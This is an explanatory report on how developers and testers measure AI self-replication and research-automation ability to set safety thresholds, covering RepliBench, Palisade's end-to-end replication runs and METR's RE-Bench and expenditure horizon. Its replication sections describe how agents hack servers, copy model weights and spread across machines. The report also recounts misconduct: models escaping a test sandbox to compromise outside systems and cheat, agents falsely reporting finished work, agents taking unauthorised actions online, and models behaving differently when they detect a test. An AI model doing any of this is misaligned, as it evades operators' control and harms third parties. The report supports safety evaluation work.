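# Measuring AI autonomy and AI research automation to set safety thresholds

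## What is measured and why thresholds depend on it

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. The companies that build them, and a few outside groups, test whether these models can operate without human help and whether they can automate AI research, which means doing some or all of the work of developing further AI systems. Developers compare the results with capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which they have said a model needs stronger safeguards. A company releases a model under its ordinary protections if the model is below the threshold, but has committed to further measures if it is above, such as tighter security around the model's files, closer monitoring of its use, or a delayed release.

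Evaluations of AI autonomy and research automation usually test an agent, which is a language model combined with software called a scaffold. The model by itself only produces text. The scaffold carries out the commands in that text, returns the results and lets the model choose its next step. A scaffold can be as simple as the loop described in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which let OpenAI's GPT-4 run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. An agent's score therefore depends on both the model and the scaffold.

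### Two dangers

An AI system replicates autonomously when it obtains resources, copies itself to new computers and keeps itself running without human help. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) adds the ability to adapt to new obstacles in the wild. Operators can switch off a program running on their own servers, but not one that pays for its own machines elsewhere. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), from METR, a research group that specialises in testing AI autonomy, describes how this could lead to computer worms that spread by tricking people as well as by exploiting software, grow to millions of copies, and might be impractical to shut down if even a small number of humans supported them.

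AI research automation could be dangerous even if no AI system escapes, because AI systems could improve the next ones, which would then improve their successors faster still. According to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, this could compress many years of progress into months in some economic models. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that automation may speed up safety work less than capabilities work, because safety is harder to measure, so dangerous abilities may arrive before the safeguards against them. Oversight could also weaken, because automated researchers would produce more code and experiments than people can review, and companies would employ fewer people who know the systems well enough to catch mistakes.

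Chan and colleagues do not treat any of this as settled. AI agents leave detailed logs and could do some of the monitoring. A shortage of computing power or the difficulty of fitting AI into real work could also limit the speed-up. Companies have given the two dangers unequal weight. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists automated AI research among the most common concerns in company policies, while only some policies cover autonomous replication. OpenAI classifies autonomous replication under research, outside the categories that have thresholds.

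### From a threat to a decision

Evaluators start with a threat model, a plausible account of how a harm would come about. Without one, a high score has no clear meaning. According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, an impressive skill becomes a dangerous capability when it weakens something that currently prevents an actor from causing a specific harm. Evaluators then choose proxy tasks, which the *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) defines as concrete, testable tasks on which performance correlates with the ability of concern. They run the model on these tasks, score it, infer what it can do, compare that with the threshold, and decide on safeguards.

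A hypothetical developer worries that a model could rent a computer and start a second copy of itself there. The developer writes one task to test this, in which the agent gets a cloud account with $100 of credit, a file of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and two hours to get a working copy running on a new machine. A success rate of 50% would trigger tighter security. The agent succeeds in 3 of 20 runs, or 15%, so the developer releases the model as usual.

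Any link here could be faulty:

- The threat model may be wrong, because a real escape might use hijacked machines or a human accomplice and never involve a rental.
- The task covers one evening's work, whereas the danger includes earning money and staying online for months.
- The score may contain errors. If the scaffold cut off the instructions in nine of the failed runs, the success rate in the sound runs was 3 of 11, or 27%.
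- The inference from score to ability fails if a better scaffold would have doubled the score, or if the model recognised the test and behaved differently.
- The threshold may sit in the wrong place. An agent with a 15% success rate and twenty independent tries succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.85²⁰, or about 96%.
- The safeguard may not fit. Security built to keep thieves out can do little about a model that gets out from the inside.

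In July 2026, according to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had broken out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. There they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. Such a run is evidence of abilities that the assigned task did not require, even though its score is useless as a measure of the task.

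*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 studies on whether each test measures the intended property, covers its full scope, and carries over to real use. None scored high on carrying over to real use. The review rated the evidence on autonomous replication "Speculative" because one of the two available studies pointed towards the ability and the other against it. That label describes the strength of the evidence, not the likelihood of replication. The review covers systems only up to mid-2025. Its more lasting point is that nobody may be able to run a fully realistic test of the most dangerous abilities responsibly, since letting a model loose to see whether it can survive on the internet would create the danger under study.

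Developers could tie safeguards to the computing power used in training or a numerical estimate of risk instead of capability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from an industry body, favours capability because it relates more directly to hazards than computing power does and is currently easier to measure than risk. But measuring capability alone can miss how people will use a system after release, so company frameworks usually add another check. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes a threshold for the capability itself, followed by a separate test of whether the model is acceptable to train further or deploy once its safeguards are in place.

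### Getting a model's best performance

Besides a task and a scaffold, an evaluation needs elicitation, which means trying to get the model's best performance before scoring it. Evaluators may write better prompts, supply better tools, train the model further on similar work or let it think for longer. If they do too little of this, the model can look safer than it is, because they may conclude that it can't do a task that someone else gets it to do after release.

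METR (2024) recommends sorting failures by how easily someone could fix them. A bug that truncates the instructions is a spurious failure, and so is a refusal on ethical grounds, which a little extra training would probably remove. Evaluators should repair such failures and rerun the task, or even count the run as a success, because the aim is to estimate what the model could do after modest improvement by someone else. When the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea, evaluators should try to fix the problem on a separate set of practice tasks, then let any remaining failures on the real test stand. Other fixes help on one kind of task and hurt on another; for example, an agent that checks every step carefully may run out of budget on a long job. METR called these recommendations informed guesses that it had not yet confirmed by experiment.

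Even good elicitation establishes only the minimum a model can do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's policy, which treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on the capabilities that may emerge in real use. Those capabilities depend a good deal on who elicits them. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluators can probably outperform amateurs but might not match a state with specialist staff and large resources. Because elicitation methods differ so much, *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities that doesn't describe the elicitation is only a claim about one testing configuration.

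Evaluators also need a human baseline, the time or score that skilled people reach on the same task. It lets them express the task's difficulty in a familiar unit, and measures such as the time horizon (the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate) depend on it. A baseline is misleading if the agent faced a harder task than the humans did. METR's guidelines mention cases where people relied on information that the agent never had, and where websites blocked anything that looked like a bot.

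A model's score can be too low because an automatic checker rejected correct work, or too high because the model had memorised the solution or engaged in reward hacking, which means exploiting the scorer instead of doing the task. So someone has to read the transcripts. METR suggests being suspicious when repeated runs on a ten-point task produce scores like 0, 9, 1, 2, 0, 8, since the cause could be an ambiguous instruction, a crashing agent or a lucky guess.

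### Working alone, helping a person, speeding up a field

People often confuse capability, uplift and acceleration when they argue about AI research automation. Capability, in the narrow sense, is what a model can do alone. Uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies the output of a person or team on given work. Acceleration is the rate of AI progress divided by an earlier rate.

These measures can differ substantially. Suppose a researcher spends 40% of the week writing code, and an AI tool makes that part five times as fast. The same week's work now takes 0.6 + 0.4/5 = 0.68 of a week, so the uplift is 1/0.68, or about 1.5. If the tool wrote code instantly, the uplift would still be only 1/0.6, or about 1.7, because the other 60% of the work has not changed. If everyone at the company uses the tool but their experiments all wait for the same chips, some of the saved time is lost to a longer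 queue, and progress speeds up by a factor of less than 1.5. The company might also double its pace by buying more chips, without any help from AI tools, so AI-attributable acceleration, the part caused by using AI, needs to be measured separately.

Each quantity needs its own kind of study. Benchmarks measure what a model does alone, but Chan and colleagues point out that these tests leave out much of real research, including its unclear goals, long projects and coordination between people. Researchers can measure uplift with randomised trials that compare people with and without AI. Those trials are expensive, and their results are hard to compare across years because the participants differ in skill. Researchers can track the rate of progress by measuring how much less computing power it takes each year to reach a fixed level of performance. This measure captures progress from every source,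 so it cannot by itself isolate AI's contribution.

Companies set thresholds on all three quantities. Examples in METR's *Common Elements* include full automation of an entry-level researcher's job (Anthropic, in a policy version since replaced), help equivalent to giving every researcher a strong assistant (OpenAI's High level), and a fivefold speed-up in progress (one route to OpenAI's Critical level). A benchmark score is direct evidence only for the first kind of threshold. To use it for the others, a developer has to infer what happens in a working laboratory from what the model does alone.

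### What a failed test and a passed test mean

Realistic tests of the worst outcomes are hard to run, so evaluators often use a rule-out evaluation, which tests the model on a task that any dangerous model should be able to do. A model that fails is below the threshold, but a pass is inconclusive because many harmless models could also pass.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability. A model with the ability would pass the test 90% of the time, and one without it would pass 40% of the time, because the test task is easier than the dangerous one. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability drops to 0.01/0.55, or about 2%, which is reassuring. If it passes, the chance rises only to 0.09/0.45, or 20%, so the developer mostly learns that it needs a harder test. If poor elicitation meant that a model with the ability would pass only half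 the time, and the other numbers stayed the same, the developer would learn almost nothing from a failure, which would lower the estimate from 10% to about 8.5%.

*Safety Cases* (2024) gives three conditions for a failure to count as proof of inability. Further training must reliably bring out the relevant skills, the model must remain unable to do the tasks as it changes after deployment, and the people who choose the tasks must be about as good at inventing dangerous strategies as the people who might use them. OpenAI gave evidence of this form in the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), which reports that GPT-4o scored 0% on autonomous replication tasks across 100 trials, though it completed some of the steps. Even if those had been 100 independent attempts at a single task, they would rule out only a success rate above about 3%, at 95% confidence.

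This method works only until models pass nearly everything. The test is then saturated, meaning it can no longer separate one model from another or establish an upper limit on what they can do. Chan and colleagues give the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which saturated all of Anthropic's cyber evaluations. Once a test is saturated, the developer has to build harder tests, find another kind of evidence, or assume that the model may be over the threshold.

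An early-warning threshold is a lower, easier-to-measure capability level, set so that work on safeguards begins before a model reaches the dangerous level. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes developers setting this safety buffer either in months or in "effective compute", roughly the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. The right size depends on how often a developer tests and how long its safeguards take to build. If a developer tests every three months and needs six months to build safeguards, a model could pass the warning level the day after a test and improve for nine months before the safeguards are ready. If AI research automation speeds up progress, the model would improve even more in those nine months. A very low warning level would give the developer enough time, but METR warned in 2023 that nobody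 could be sure of building tests that catch early signs without constantly raising false alarms.

### How the practice arose

The practice took shape in 2023, when the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluations team later became METR, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for the ability to gain resources and evade human control. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* says that ARC found GPT-4 ineffective at replicating itself, in preliminary tests without any fine-tuning by ARC. In a well-known episode, GPT-4 got a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that researchers had given the model its account on the hiring site and had suggested hiring someone. In May 2023, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues) proposed using the results of such tests in decisions on training, deployment and security.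 That September, METR, then called ARC Evals, published its case for responsible scaling policies, in which a company states in advance which abilities it could not yet handle safely. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write such policies. By METR's count, twelve companies had published one by December 2025, and nine of the twelve policies contained capability thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds.

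## Tests of autonomous replication

In 2023, ARC found GPT-4 ineffective at replicating itself, but the result gave little idea of how far away success was. A model that can do none of the work and a model that gets stuck at the last step both fail a test of the whole process. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that tests advanced AI systems, therefore split replication into parts and tested each one. AISI's *RepliBench*, published in April 2025, contains 86 tasks in 20 families, although one passage of AISI's announcement gives the number of tasks as 65.

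### How RepliBench works

AISI adapted fault tree analysis, a method engineers use to trace a failure back to the events that could cause it. The Institute started from a model running independently on the internet and worked backwards to four abilities that the model would need:

- obtaining resources, meaning the money or computing power to run new copies
- obtaining its own weights from the controlled environment that holds them
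- replicating onto compute, meaning setting up a working copy on a new machine
- persistence, meaning keeping access to those machines and staying out of human control for long periods

AISI divided these further into pieces small enough to test, and each piece became a task family. The tasks in a family test the same ability at different levels of difficulty. In the family on obtaining weights, for example, the weights are more strongly secured in some tasks than in others. Other families test whether an agent can open a cloud account, pass an identity check, or set up a copy that can itself make another copy. All the tasks run in a sealed environment, which uses simulated services in place of real payment processors and cloud companies wherever possible.

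AISI reported its 2025 results as pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If an agent succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, pass@10 is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰. An agent that succeeds on 10% of attempts has a pass@10 of about 65%, and one that succeeds on only about 6.7% still reaches 50%. Pass@10 is a reasonable score for a step that an agent can easily retry, such as filling in a form, but it is too generous for a step where the first failure alerts a security team.

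The Institute tested seven frontier models. The best had a pass@10 above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 when counting only the hardest variants. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) identifies this model as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Models did well with clearly defined interfaces, such as the websites of companies that rent out computing power. They had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. Every model failed the identity check, and the models struggled to set up lasting deployments from scratch or get past more realistic defences around the weights.

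### The trend from 2023 to 2025

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, tracks 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. The best model from early 2023 had an average success rate below 5% over ten attempts at each task, and by summer 2025 two models had exceeded 60%. This measure is stricter than pass@10. A model that succeeds in 60% of independent attempts at a task has a pass@10 of 99.99% on it.

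The average combines uneven results. In the third quarter of 2025, the leading models were best at obtaining money and computing power, which come early in the process, and weaker at copying themselves onto new machines and staying there. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) found a similar weakness with a separate benchmark that grades replication and persistence on different scales. The models tested had trouble keeping track of earlier information and making decisions when several agents worked together. AISI concluded that the models of the time were unlikely to replicate under real-world conditions.

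### From the parts to the whole chain

AISI claims only that "if models can't perform all these tasks, they likely can't autonomously replicate". This claim depends on AISI's account of what replication requires. As with any rule-out evaluation, passing every task doesn't show that a model has the capability, because the model may still fail to combine the tasks.

An agent that succeeds 60% of the time at each of four independent stages completes the whole chain 0.6⁴, or about 13%, of the time. Ten fresh attempts would raise its chance of at least one success to 75%. Real stages are not independent, however. Careless work early on can ruin a later stage, which makes the chain harder to complete than this calculation implies. But an agent that has handled one difficult stage well may be more likely than average to handle the next, which makes the chain easier.

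Air and colleagues, at the AI safety group Palisade Research, tested the whole replication process by telling agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable server on a test network and install a working copy of a model there without human help. The table gives results for four models from the Qwen family, whose weights anyone can download. The last number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, or individual weights. The figures exclude runs in which the model refused.

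| Model | Runs | Gained full control of the server | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 25 | 36% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 58% | 33% |

Skill at breaking in did not reliably predict overall success. Qwen3.6-35B gained control most often but produced fewer working copies than two models that gained control less often. Qwen3.5-122B lost the most runs at the handover, when the agent that had broken in passed the job to a second agent. The second agent found the model's files in only about 40% of the runs that had gained control. A suite that tested breaking in and copying separately could have missed this weakness, because the handover falls between the two tasks. The samples are small, though, and the difference between 19% and 33% could be due to chance.

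Closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, improved quickly on the same test. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs. One successor reached 16% in November, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 81% in February 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never succeeded, but GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, succeeded in 33% of runs. These models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of Qwen3.5-122B from files already on the starting machine. Their scores measure how well they break in and deploy a model, but not whether they can steal well-guarded weights, which RepliBench found to be difficult for models.

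Air and colleagues also tested whether the copies could make further copies. Qwen3.5-122B's success rate was 9% on the second step of the chain and 6% on the third. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B received a single instruction and spread from one machine to three others in turn, across three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes, after which the researchers stopped it. This shows that the whole chain is possible against easy targets, which the evidence reviewed by Uuk and colleagues up to mid-2025 had left uncertain. It does not show how often a chain of that length would succeed.

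### When a failed part is a real bottleneck

Failure on one part rules out replication only if every available route requires that part, which is hard to establish. For example, AISI thought that failing the identity check in RepliBench would keep a model out of the traditional financial system unless a person helped. But a model that obtains cryptocurrency may not need a bank account, and a model that takes over other people's machines does not have to pay for them. The agents in the Palisade tests got their computing power by breaking into computers, so failing an identity check would not have stopped them.

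The same part can also be a barrier for one model and not for another. An open-weight model does not have to steal its weights, because they are already public. Some agents in the Palisade tests noticed this without prompting and downloaded a public copy instead of transferring the one on their machine. CSIS makes the related point that, for dangerous capabilities in general, the barriers left between an actor and a harmful outcome depend on what the actor already has. A human accomplice with a bank account and rented servers could supply two of the abilities that AISI tests. Results from a suite like RepliBench are therefore easier to use in a safety argument if the developer states which model, helpers and routes to replication the argument covers.

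A developer that relies on a bottleneck to place a model below a threshold also needs the bottleneck to last. AISI expected later models to score substantially higher on the identity check, because image generation had advanced since its tests. A developer that had relied on failure at this check would have needed to test again within months.

Models sometimes failed for reasons other than a lack of ability. AISI saw them report that they had finished a task when they had done nothing, skip parts that seemed ethically dubious, and refuse to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated. The last behavior shows evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested.

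### Simulated services and real ones

A simulated service can make replication look easier than it is. The Palisade servers each had one planted flaw and no further defences. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, likened many such environments to "soft jelly" and said that the results might look far less alarming in a company network with even moderate monitoring. He also pointed to the size of the files, since sending 100 gigabytes across a company's network for every new copy would be very conspicuous. Persistence is probably the hardest part to simulate well, because a copy that runs for months has to survive software updates, unpaid bills and people looking for it, none of which fit into a short test.

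Simulation can also make replication look too hard. A simulated website usually has only the routes its designers thought of, whereas on the internet an agent can leave a well-defended machine and look for a weaker one among millions. AISI adds that its results may understate the most that models can do, because it often could not train them further, did not give them the maximum computing time, and did not always build a special scaffold. These errors do not cancel out predictably, so a RepliBench score is better evidence of differences between models tested under the same conditions than of the chance that any of them would succeed outside the test.

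Gökmen (2026) reported in *AI models used fake identities to target real people during testing* that agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 AISI cybersecurity tests. Such incidents in 2026 add evidence that agents sometimes act against real systems and people without being told to.

### Whether a model would try

Most replication tests include an instruction to replicate, so they measure ability rather than inclination. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that even a perfect RepliBench score would not show that a model would try to replicate spontaneously. AISI's 2025 report said there was not yet evidence of models spontaneously attempting replication.

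Other researchers have tested whether agents replicate without being told to. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes an experiment in which an agent manages a computer service that comes under heavy load or runs short of resources, and evaluators watch whether the agent copies itself. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study of this kind by Zhang and colleagues in which more than half of the tested models attempted replication. This result does not necessarily contradict AISI's findings. Adding copies is a normal way to keep an overloaded service running, so an agent that does it on machines it already manages may be trying to do its job. Doing so may show poor judgement about limits, but it is weak evidence that the agent would try to escape its operators.

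### From one copy to a dangerous population

A single escaped copy might be little more than a nuisance. The harms AISI describes range from a particularly malignant spam bot to costly cyberattacks. In METR's rogue replication threat model, which Air and colleagues date to 2024, agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown are a distinct class of threat. For a population of such agents to grow, each copy must on average produce more than one other before someone removes it. If defenders find every copy after it has made five attempts, a success rate of 6% per attempt gives each copy 0.3 successors on average, and the population dies out. At 33%, each copy leaves 1.65 successors, and the population grows about twelvefold in five generations. Both rates come from the Palisade tests, so they are probably too high for defended machines. Tests of the model alone cannot settle whether a population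 would grow, because with fast enough detection it would shrink even at the 33% success rate.

Growth also requires suitable hardware. Sceptics argue that capable models are too large to move around efficiently and could not find enough computing power to run independently. Anthropic addressed this objection in experiments, published on 12 October 2026, that tested replication on cheap, poorly secured household devices. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could do many of the necessary steps but struggled to complete the sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in simplified tests with some security steps removed. The Indian Express' *AI could ‘self-replicate’ and hijack internet, warns Anthropic* adds that one experiment ran a small Google model across a network of 15 Android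 TV boxes.

Anthropic projected that small models would be able to replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate, though it expected them to spread slowly. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) quotes several outside experts' reactions. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found the technical work interesting but saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, was more worried, because a program that could work out how to break into unfamiliar devices without relying on a central service might be hard to contain. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought it was reasonable to consider the scenario, but said nobody yet knew how likely it was.

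The experiments weaken the objection about size but don't remove it. A model with 26 billion parameters still takes up about 52 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, a common storage format. Anthropic found that models in this range were the ones that struggled with the full sequence. But in the Palisade tests, Qwen3.6-27B did at least as well as a previous-generation model more than four times its size, so a limit based on size may not last long.

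As models' scores on replication tests have risen, companies have given replication less weight in their safety policies. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's policy at first made autonomous replication a trigger for its ASL-3 safeguards, a stricter set of protections. The 2024 version reduced it to a "checkpoint" that did not by itself require them, and the 2026 version dropped it from the ASL-3 thresholds. OpenAI now treats replication as a research category, so it no longer holds up a release there either. A developer that wanted to restore such a threshold would need evidence that current models fail against defended targets, or that defenders would find and remove the copies faster than the copies could spread, because it could no longer rely on the models failing easy end-to-end tests.

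## Research engineering tests scored against human experts

An agent that can copy itself onto a server may still be a poor researcher, so a developer that sets a threshold for AI research needs other tests. Evaluators usually give agents and skilled people the same research problem and compare the results. This is fairly easy when a computer can score the answer, as when the task is to make a program run faster, but much harder when the problem has no agreed answer and only a specialist can judge the work. Most of the evidence so far comes from problems that a computer can score.

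### RE-Bench

METR published RE-Bench, short for Research Engineering Benchmark, in November 2024. Each of its seven environments gives the agent a computer with graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips on which AI models train), some starting code, and a goal that a program can score. The goals are to:

- speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model, while keeping the resulting weights almost the same
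- write a faster kernel, a small program that runs directly on a GPU
- repair a language model with a corrupted embedding layer, the part that turns words into numbers
- build a model that fills in missing words, using only a short list of permitted operations
- predict from small training runs how best to set up a larger one
- train GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, to answer questions
- write a scaffold that gets a language model to solve programming problems in the language Rust

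METR also collected 71 eight-hour attempts by human experts. According to *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which makes a similar comparison for another test, METR let these experts use language models. The baseline therefore reflects how people performed with the AI help available in 2024, and it is probably a little higher than it would be without that help.

Some tasks measure seconds and others measure prediction error, so METR converts the results to a common scale. The starting solution scores 0, and a reference solution that a person wrote scores 1:

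normalised score = (result − start) / (reference − start)

Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that, on the fine-tuning task, the original script took 300 seconds, the reference solution took 94, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's version took 47. Gemini saved 253 seconds and the reference solution saved 206, so the score is 253/206, or about 1.23. If the scorer uses the logarithm of the time, which treats every halving as equally valuable, the score is ln(300/47)/ln(300/94), or about 1.60. Google DeepMind describes the result as double the human baseline score, which matches neither calculation but does match the ratio of the two running times, 94/47.

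The choice of scale could affect a threshold. On the plain scale, even a script that finished instantly would score 300/206, or about 1.46, so no model could reach a threshold of 1.5 on this task. The logarithmic scale has no upper limit.

The score also depends on how many attempts the agent gets. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes an evaluation of an earlier model in which the agent got 16 two-hour attempts per task and only the best counted. Google DeepMind estimated this best score by running 24 attempts, repeatedly drawing samples of 16, and taking the highest score in each sample. Sixteen attempts take 32 hours in total, as long as four of METR's human attempts. Counting the best of many attempts raises scores considerably, as pass@10 does in RepliBench. The method is fair when an agent can see its scores and keep its best version. In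 the task about predicting a larger training run, the agent can't see its score, so Google DeepMind averaged the runs instead.

### Why agents led early and people led later

With two hours each, the agents of 2024 outscored the human experts on RE-Bench, but the experts scored higher when both had more time. METR (2026) reports the same pattern in PaperBench, an OpenAI test in which agents reproduce published AI research. It explains the pattern with an "apple-picking model". Agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, like someone who can reach only the lower branches, but they find these quickly and cheaply. A longer or second run mostly finds the same ones. People start more slowly, probably because they have to read unfamiliar code first, but they can find other kinds of improvement, so they keep making progress.

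A comparison at a single time limit can therefore favour either the AI or the human experts. Longer limits are more relevant to a threshold about automating research, because real research projects last weeks or months.

### Release decisions based on RE-Bench

Google DeepMind used RE-Bench to decide whether Gemini 3 Pro had reached either of the company's two thresholds for AI research, one for automating a whole research team's work at similar cost and one for speeding up AI progress. It ran five of the seven tasks, leaving out the two that need internet access. The company reasoned that RE-Bench covers only a narrow part of what AI researchers do, so a model that scores low on it is unlikely to speed up AI progress much, which makes this a rule-out evaluation. In November 2025, Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was "substantially below" its alert threshold, meaning its early-warning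 threshold.

In February 2026, Google DeepMind reported an average of 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode, compared with 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. It again found the model below the alert threshold, but neither document gives the threshold as a number, so readers can infer only that it is higher than 1.27. They can't tell whether Gemini 3.1 Pro was far below the threshold or would have crossed it with another gain of the same size. Google DeepMind assumes that if a model is below the alert threshold, no model the company develops before the next regular test will reach the dangerous level. Outsiders can't check this assumption without knowing the threshold.

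The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google had run the safety tests but published only a quick summary. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's web page *The Frontier Safety Framework* still listed a full safety report only for Gemini 3 Pro.

The threshold could reasonably be set above 1, because the reference solution is not the best possible one and an agent that matches it on a short, well-defined task is still a long way from replacing a research team. But the company argued that a model is unlikely to speed up research as long as its score stays low, and an average of 1.27 is hard to call low. If that average covers the same five tasks and the fine-tuning result counts as 2, the other four tasks average only about 1.09. Even so, a developer with scores like these can no longer rely on RE-Bench and needs some other reason to believe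 that its model can't speed up research.

Amazon used RE-Bench without publishing any scores from it. Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*, describe the company's model at work on three of the tasks:

- On the corrupted model, Nova 2.0 Lite correctly found that the two models used different names for the same layer. It then copied the weights across without checking that the layers were the same size, and the copy failed.
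- On the fine-tuning script, it changed settings that altered the final weights too much, and reached a valid solution by trial and error.
- On the restricted model, it tried one design after another but skipped the training step, without which a submission doesn't count.

Amazon's threshold describes a system that replaces human researchers altogether, and Krishna and colleagues concluded that Nova 2.0 Lite's behaviour did not suggest this ability. METR reached the same conclusion, mainly from the transcripts and scores on standard benchmarks. Amazon also gave METR information that helped it rule out severe under-elicitation and estimate how long Amazon had used the model internally before release.

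The transcripts are useful evidence because they show why the model failed. An agent that skips the training step is not close to running a research programme. However, Krishna and colleagues do not say what score or other result would have changed Amazon's decision. This matters little for a weak model, but if a model finished most of the tasks, two careful readers of the same transcripts could disagree, and Amazon would have no stated rule for resolving the disagreement.

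### The expenditure horizon

RE-Bench compares agents with a solution that someone has already found, and its cost comparison leaves out the computing power that experiments use. In July 2026, METR proposed a measure without these limits, called the expenditure horizon. It is the budget at which an AI agent and human researchers achieve the same improvement. Human researchers achieve more than the agent with larger budgets and less with smaller ones.

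METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project in which volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy as fast as possible on eight GPUs. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR (2026) had argued in April that such contests are especially useful when the task resembles real AI research and a long history of contributions shows roughly how much human effort each gain took. The speedrun has also influenced real research. Muon, a now widely used method for adjusting a model's weights during training, was first developed there.

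Suppose people can speed up the training by 1% for every $2,500 of work, and an invented agent produces the results in the last column:

| Money spent | Speed-up from people | Speed-up from the agent |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| $1,000 | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| $3,000 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| $5,000 | 2.0% | 1.3% |

The curves cross at $3,000, which is this agent's expenditure horizon. A sensible manager would switch to people well before then, because raising spending from $1,000 to $3,000 adds only 0.2% to the speed-up from the agent but would add 0.8% to the speed-up from people. If the manager switches at $1,000, the agent has already delivered a 1% speed-up that would have cost $2,500 in human work, a saving of $1,500. METR considers this saving a somewhat better guide to an agent's economic value than the horizon, but harder to estimate. The calculation assumes that the agent's work doesn't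 make the remaining improvements more expensive for people to find.

#### Pricing the human work

METR's figure of $2,500 for each 1% speed-up is very uncertain. Two prolific contributors estimated that they had spent 142 hours on six records. Together these records brought a 9.8% speed-up, so each 1% took about 14.5 hours. METR also asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate the effort behind every record from the code and the discussion around it. For the six records, the model's total was more than a third below the contributors' total, and its estimates for individual records matched theirs only weakly. METR scaled the model's estimates up to correct for the low total and settled on about 16 hours for each 1%. At $150 an hour, that comes to $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

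This figure excludes some of the human effort. One contributor spent about 500 hours over a year thinking and talking about ideas, and three of the six records drew on papers by other researchers. METR also counted GPU costs for the agents but not for the people, though this makes little difference. The two contributors each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs in total, or very roughly $170 to $500 per record, compared with about $3,600 of labour.

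#### Separating gains from noise

METR ran agents based on six models. The agents started from a record of 85.56 seconds set in March 2026. Each could spend up to $10,000 on model use and experiments over five days, with 32 GPUs available.

Training time varies slightly between runs of the same code. An agent that tries hundreds of variants and keeps the fastest will therefore seem to make progress even if none of its ideas work. Suppose the times of identical runs have a standard deviation of 0.3 seconds. The fastest of 100 useless variants, each run once, will on average look about 0.75 seconds faster than the original, a false gain of nearly 0.9%. METR told its agents to confirm promising ideas with eight runs each. If the agent in this example averaged eight runs of every variant, the false gain would shrink to about 0.3%.

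When the agents had finished, METR reran every apparent improvement at least 40 times. The new measurements remove the bias because a variant that won by luck is no more likely than any other to be lucky again. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared. The other four models kept some of theirs and had horizons from $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon and made the training about 1.5% faster, while GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster and had a horizon of $2,300. METR values all the human work on the speedrun at about $250,000, so even the best agent was better value than people only for budgets up to just over 1% of that.

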